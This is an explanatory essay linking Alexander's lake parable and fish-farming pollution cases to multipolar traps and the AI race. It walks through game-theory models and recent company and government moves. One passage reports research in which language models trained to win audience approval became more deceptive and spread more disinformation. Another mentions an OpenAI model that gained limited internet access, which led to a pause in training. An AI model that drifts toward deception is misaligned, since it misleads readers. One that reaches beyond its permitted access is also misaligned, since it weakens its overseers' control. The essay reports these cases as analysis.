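The Faroe Islands went further towards sole ownership. After a disease outbreak in the early 2000s, the government's "one company, one fjord" policy gave individual companies exclusive production areas and required them to leave sites empty at coordinated times. Lavoie and Nøstbakken credit the policy with helping to control disease, but warn that the case isn't directly comparable with Norway's.

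### Chile's virus

Chile's salmon industry grew faster than its rules. It had expanded at double-digit rates for more than twenty years when infectious salmon anaemia, a viral disease, broke out on a large scale in 2008. Iizuka and Katz (2010), in *Natural resource industries, 'tragedy of the commons'*, blame the outbreak on overuse of the shared water and inadequate environmental monitoring. The disease cut production by two-thirds, according to Asche, Cojocaru and Sikveland, in *Market Shocks in Salmon Aquaculture*. Torrissen, Jones and colleagues (2013), in *Salmon lice*, write that more than 20,000 farming and processing jobs were lost, and attribute the losses to lice as well as the virus.

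Unlike the farmers on Alexander's lake, the Chilean firms may not have foreseen the decline. Iizuka and Katz describe a slow decline that people in the industry did not always recognize, so ignorance probably caused some of the damage that would be blamed on incentives alone in the parable.

The industry survived the crisis. Chile reformed its regulations, and Rethink Priorities' *Mapping salmon welfare* puts the country's current share of the world's farmed salmon at 29 per cent, second only to Norway's.

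The outbreak also prompted a theoretical model, *Disease risk and market structure in salmon aquaculture*, in which the risk of disease falls as ownership within a location becomes more concentrated. But the risk rises when the local firms produce more fish elsewhere, perhaps because an outbreak then threatens less of their business. This qualifies the lake's simple rule about 301 farms, since an owner with 301 farms on this lake and several thousand on others might look after the water less carefully than an owner whose farms are all on this lake.

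### Limits that nobody enforced

Jatiluhur, a large reservoir in West Java, Indonesia, resembles Alexander's lake more closely than any Norwegian fjord does. Its fish farmers keep carp, tilapia and catfish in floating cages, and the waste feeds algae and uses up oxygen. Taskov, Telfer and colleagues (2021), in *Managing aquaculture in multi-use freshwater bodies*, counted the cages on satellite images and surveyed 112 farms in 2015. The government had estimated that the reservoir could support 6,345 standard units, each seven metres square. The researchers counted 47,662 in 2016 and 45,692 in images from 2019 and 2020.

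The government had a limit, official farming zones and, from 2018, a presidential regulation that called for the removal of every cage. Inside the zones, the number of units fell by 24 per cent between 2016 and 2020. Outside them, where farming was illegal, it rose by 29 per cent between 2016 and 2019, which cancelled most of the reduction. Earlier clearances had also failed, and Taskov and colleagues mention influential lobby groups behind the illegal farms. Steve's threat of a fine works only if farmers expect to have to pay it, and farmers on Jatiluhur evidently didn't expect that.

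The case differs from the parable in ways that affect the remedy. Alexander fixes the number of farms at a thousand, but many newcomers started farming on the reservoir. Most of the surveyed farms were not unusually dirty. On average they released about 18 kilograms of phosphorus per tonne of fish, within the 20 kilograms that international standards allow. Bringing every farm up to standard would not have solved the problem, because there were too many farms. Sewage and factory waste also flow into the reservoir, and would continue to do so if every cage were removed.

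Taskov and colleagues suggest targeting the companies that make the feed. The feed contained about 1.8 per cent phosphorus, but carp need only about 0.7 per cent, and lowering it to that level would cut the farms' phosphorus pollution by about 60 per cent. A regulator would have far fewer firms to watch, and no individual farmer could gain by switching the improvement off. This option doesn't exist in Alexander's lake, where the only remedy is a filter that each farmer controls.

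Lake Batur, on Bali, followed a similar course. A study by the local fisheries department and Udayana University put its capacity at 10,047 cage plots, or about 1 per cent of the lake's surface. Farmers had 5,625 plots in 2017, passed the limit in 2019, and had 12,200 in 2021 and 18,768 by 2022. The last figure comes from a count on online maps and the earlier ones from the department, so the change of method may explain part of the final jump. The limit appears to have failed partly because penalties were weak. At Lake Toba, on Sumatra, Taskov and colleagues report resistance to removing fish farms.

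Some governments have decided to close farms instead of regulating them. China removed fish farms from large bodies of fresh water in 2018, and Canada has announced a ban on open-net salmon farming in British Columbia from 2029. On Alexander's figures, the farmers would earn nothing under a complete ban, the same as under unlimited pollution. A ban makes sense only if it helps people or wildlife outside the industry, and his lake has none. People outside the industry do depend on the Jatiluhur reservoir, which is part of a river system that supplies nearly 80 per cent of Jakarta's water.

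## From the lake to multipolar traps and the AI race

*Meditations on Moloch* explains the lake and its thirteen other examples with one rule. People compete for something, such as profit, and get an opportunity to gain more of it by giving up something else they value. "Those who take it prosper. Those who don't take it die out." Eventually all the survivors have made the same sacrifice, so they are all worse off and none has an advantage. Alexander calls this kind of competition a *multipolar trap*.

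### What restrains the traps

Alexander gives four reasons why life can be as pleasant as it is even if such traps are common. People sometimes have resources to spare, and can spend them on things that don't help them compete. Cruelty has physical limits, since a slave owner who starves his workers gets less work out of them. Competitors often have to please people to win. A coffee plantation, for example, must grow coffee that Americans will buy and pay wages that Ethiopians will accept. Finally, governments, guilds and social codes punish people who would otherwise sacrifice other values to compete.

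He expects technology to weaken the first three. If a plantation discovers a pesticide that raises its yield but sickens its customers, it will use it as long as the customers don't find out. A plantation that buys coffee-picking robots no longer has to attract workers. Technology's effect on coordination is less clear. In a comment on Armstrong's blog post *Moloch* (2014), published the week after the essay, a reader summarized the essay as saying that technology can help people coordinate but can also make conflicts worse by giving every side more power. Armstrong suggested that better-informed customers could punish the plantation. A commenter replied that the American food industry had lobbied for laws to stop activists from filming farm animals.

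The lake is an odd illustration of this worry because its farmers were earning nothing before anyone invented the filter. The new technology gave them their first chance of clean water, and a filter that cost less than $1 a month would end the trap.

### Shared damage and lost contests

Alexander puts the lake among the ten examples in which competition is so intense that anyone who holds out is eliminated. But no farm on the lake has to close because it filters. A farm that filters loses money only when more than 700 others don't, and its owner can then stop the loss by turning off the filter. Steve also doesn't win any customers from his neighbours, and his waste would cost them as much if he sold his fish on another continent.

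The essay's clothing manufacturer fits the rule better. If he pays his workers more, he has to raise his prices, and cheaper rivals drive him out of business. Commenters on Armstrong's post suggested established names for this. One proposed the economist Robert Frank's "positional arms race", in which countries all buy more bombs and the balance of power doesn't change. Another proposed "externalities". Armstrong answered that Alexander's idea was broader, because the pesticide does its harm through the customers' ignorance.

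The lake and the arms race both leave everyone poorer and no one ahead, but they differ in what happens to a lone cooperator. A farmer who keeps filtering loses money but still helps the other farms, while a country that disarms alone may lose a war. The race to build AI resembles the arms race because a lead is valuable only if rivals lack it, and it resembles the lake because a serious accident could hurt everybody.

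### Language models competing for an audience

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested the competitive part of the idea. They trained two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches, election statements and social media posts. Each task used 1,024 real product descriptions, candidate biographies or news articles for training and another 1,024 for testing. Each model wrote competing versions of each text, and GPT-4o-mini, playing twenty readers with different personalities, chose between them. El and Zou then trained the model on the winning versions. In a second method, they also trained it to predict the readers' comments.

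Harmful content, as judged by GPT-4o, became more common in nine of the ten combinations of model and type of harm, although the models were instructed to stay truthful. After training with comments, Llama won about 56 per cent of sales contests against its untrained self, and the share of its pitches that misrepresented the product rose from 2.28 to 2.60 per cent. Qwen won about 57.5 per cent of its social media contests, while disinformation rose from 1.66 to 4.79 per cent of its posts. The abstract gives that last change as a 188.6 per cent increase, which is correct but makes a fairly rare fault sound common. It also pairs a 6.3 per cent gain in sales with a 14 per cent rise in deceptive marketing, though the two figures come from different training methods. The method that produced the 6.3 per cent gain raised misrepresentation by 5.7 per cent.

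Some results don't look like a trade of honesty for success. Qwen's sales pitches became more misleading but won hardly any more contests, and Llama's social media posts won more often while containing less disinformation. Real people preferred the trained Llama's sales pitches in 520 of 925 comparisons, so the gains were not limited to simulated readers.

The experiment supports Alexander's claim that competing for approval can make competitors less honest. It doesn't test whether honest competitors disappear, since none could go out of business. The models also learned from their own winning drafts instead of reacting to a rival's tactics. Finally, the harm falls on readers, whereas the fish farmers pollute their own water.

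### AI companies on the lake

In the AI race, the filter is safety work, such as testing a model for longer before releasing it, and the waste is the added risk of a disaster that would hurt everyone. Steve is the first company to skimp on safety. The Filter Pact is an agreement to go carefully, Mike is whoever refuses to sign, and the king is a government that can punish skimping.

Alexander himself has worried about Mike in the AI race. Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, summarizes a later post in which he gave reasons to dislike the idea of slowing AI down. One was that the careful companies would slow down and the reckless ones would get there first. Another was that a worldwide agreement would have to include countries that are large, frightening and hard to talk to. The king is also a worry. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that an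 American monopoly on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, could empower dictators within the United States.

*Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, is an early mathematical model of the race. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and a maximum, μ, and each chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, capability minus safety, wins. If the winner's safety level is *s*, its AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everybody. When a rival succeeds, a losing team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 a team values a rival's success as much as its own, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

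Suppose that nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. A team that cuts its safety slightly is more likely to win, but its victory is more dangerous. With *n* teams, the two effects balance when each team's safety is μ/(*en*), capped at 1, which is full safety. If μ is 3 and enmity is 1, three teams choose full safety, while four run a 25 per cent risk of disaster, much as three owners of the lake would filter and four would not. If enmity among the four falls to 0.75, they also choose full safety.

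Better information can increase the danger. With two teams, and both μ and enmity set at 1, the risk is 50 per cent when neither team knows its own capability and 67 per cent when each does. This is consistent with the farmers' need to see one another's filters, because the dangerous knowledge is about capability rather than precautions. An inspector could avoid the problem by confirming that a rival was careful without revealing its capability.

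*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) also finds that more competitors make a race more dangerous. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most mental work at least as well as people.) When there are more than a certain number of firms, they all keep racing even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value, because a firm that dropped out would give up its chance of winning and still suffer from a rival's disaster. But in the paper's model, a firm that can convincingly commit to going slowly makes its rivals slow down too, whereas a farmer's filter never changes his neighbours' best choice.

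### Two labs and three games

In this example with invented figures, the result depends heavily on how the risks add up. Two labs each choose whether to do safety work or skip it. If only one lab skips it, that lab gains an edge worth 10 and its rival loses 10. If both skip it, the edges cancel. Each lab that skips safety work also adds to a risk that both labs share, and the table shows the resulting loss.

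| Cost of the added risk to each lab | Both careful | One skips: skipper / careful lab | Both skip | Type of game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 for every skip | 0 each | 4 / −16 | −12 each | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 15 for every skip | 0 each | −5 / −25 | −30 each | Care is dominant |
| 15 for the first skip, 6 for the second | 0 each | −5 / −25 | −21 each | Trust dilemma |

When every skip lowers both labs' payoffs by 6, a lab does better by skipping whatever its rival does, since 4 beats 0 and −12 beats −16. The lake with two farms has the same structure. When every skip lowers both payoffs by 15, the risk outweighs the edge, and neither lab needs a pact to keep it from skipping. A lab's gain from skipping is 10 minus this loss whatever its rival does, so if the loss is the same for every skip, one choice is always dominant unless the loss is exactly 10.

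The two costs may well differ, however. If one reckless lab has already made a disaster likely, a second can't make it much more likely. The result is a *trust dilemma*, in which each lab prefers to be careful if the other is careful (0 against −5) and to skip if the other skips (−21 against −25). On these figures, each lab will be careful without the threat of a fine if it thinks the other is more than 44 per cent likely to be careful.

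### Is the AI race a prisoner's dilemma?

People often describe the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma, and the phrase appears in the title of a report from RAND, an American research institute, *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*. Grace argues that whether the race is one depends on the risk of disaster. In her example, which uses made-up numbers, building AI costs 1 unit, a side that builds alone takes 10 from the other, and if anybody builds, there is a chance that everyone loses 10 instead. If that chance is 50 per cent, building alone is worth −1 on average, so a side does better to stay out if the other does. If the other side builds, joining in is worth −6 on average and staying out −10, so it does better to build. By the same arithmetic, the game is an ordinary arms race when the risk is below 45 per cent and a trust dilemma when it is between 45 and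 90 per cent. Above 90 per cent, nobody should build.

A 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, gives a more general threshold. Let *W* be how good winning is and *D* how bad disaster is, both compared with a world where nobody builds. Building alone is a bad bet when the chance of disaster exceeds *W*/(*W* + *D*). This threshold is 10 per cent if disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, and 1 per cent if it is 99 times as bad. A commenter pointed out that *W* might be very large for a leader who expects superintelligence to cure ageing in time to save his own life. That would raise the threshold and bring back the prisoner's dilemma.

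In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) apply the argument to states. For the sake of argument, they accept the racers' premise that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage. If that is true, rivals would have reason to attack the project before it succeeded, losing control of the system would be catastrophic, and the few people who controlled it could overthrow their own democracy. Two well-informed states should therefore both prefer restraint, and each would race only if it expected the other to.

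In Katzke and Futerman's example, mutual restraint is worth 10 to each state and a mutual race is worth 1. Their table gives 2 to a state that holds back alone and 0 to the one that races, which would make restraint the better choice whatever the other state did, so these two figures are presumably the wrong way round. With the figures corrected, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that the other will. That fits their view that inspections needn't be perfect, but it depends on defeat, meaning holding back while the other races, being only slightly worse (0) than a mutual race (1). People who want to race generally think that defeat would be terrible, and if it were worth −50, a state would need to be about 86 per cent sure that the other would hold back.

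In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) find conditions that support each side of the argument. They assume that racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe, then vary how bad the catastrophe would be and how far one state leads the other. When the two states are nearly level and fear defeat more than catastrophe, racing is the only stable outcome. As the catastrophe becomes more severe, the game turns into a trust dilemma, and eventually both states prefer to pause whatever the other does. If one state is well ahead, it may pause while the other races to catch up, which can't happen among a thousand identical farms.

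They add that states act on the risk as they perceive it. Lawfare quotes Pete Hegseth, the US defense secretary, as saying that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". (Alignment means getting an AI to do what people intend.) A government that believes this will treat the race as a prisoner's dilemma, even if the true odds make it something else. For the same reason, the fact that companies are racing is poor evidence that they are right to. Grace (2026) repeats in *AI as a Trojan horse race* that going fast is not clearly good for companies, even from a selfish point of view.

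Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher on AI governance, disputes the premise that the United States and China are racing for decisive superiority. He calls it a "dangerous fiction" that could make itself true, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a 2026 article by one of his co-authors. The article points out that China's main AI plan concentrates on using AI throughout industry and doesn't mention AGI. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes a passage saying that the real race to AGI is mostly among companies headquartered in the United States. Alibaba's chief executive, however, has announced a roadmap to superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment, which is some evidence against this view. But if Ó hÉigeartaigh is right, the lake describes American companies better than the two countries, and those companies already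 have a government that could act as king.

### What the companies have done

Two of them made their safety rules depend partly on what their rivals did. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 allowed the company to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, in its 2025 versions, said that the company might lower its safeguards if a competitor went ahead without equivalent ones, because it would then add little to the risk. Players in a trust dilemma reason this way, unlike Alexander's farmers, who would switch off their filters even if every neighbour's were running.

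In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to build tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, opposes a general pause, but in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) he proposed legislation that would require risk assessments and outside testing and let the government block risky training. Under his plan, a lab would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

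David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that companies were bending regulation to their own advantage, Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). The parable suggests a more innocent motive, since every farmer is $700 a month better off under an honest king. In an article on Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, the Harris School of Public Policy (2026) likewise explains that firms may want common rules because these relieve the pressure to sacrifice safety. But AI companies, unlike the farms, are not identical, so a rule that a large lab could easily afford to follow might shut out a small one. Having fewer competitors also makes the race safer in Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, so the plan could protect established companies and reduce the danger at the same time.

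The companies' agreement so far is closer to the Filter Pact. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed in September 2026, is voluntary. Reuters, in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026), reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later. Auditors might be enough in a trust dilemma, because each company mainly needs to know that the others are being careful. In a prisoner's dilemma, they would deter cheating only if a bad report harmed the company. All six companies are American, so the accord also leaves Chinese developers in Mike's position.

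OpenAI has sometimes slowed down without any agreement. In August 2026, it announced a two-week pause in some of its training. From 20 September to 1 October, it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models after one of them gained limited internet access, as it explained in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026). It also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which its safety chief said had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests, according to Reuters.

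OpenAI took on the burden of these delays alone, which no farmer on the lake would do. One likely reason is that an unsafe model loses its maker customers and damages its reputation. The company therefore benefits from its own caution, much as a salmon farmer gets a good part of the benefit of treating his fish for lice. The delays were also short, and a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November. Losing a few weeks is a much smaller loss than letting a rival take a lead that might be permanent.
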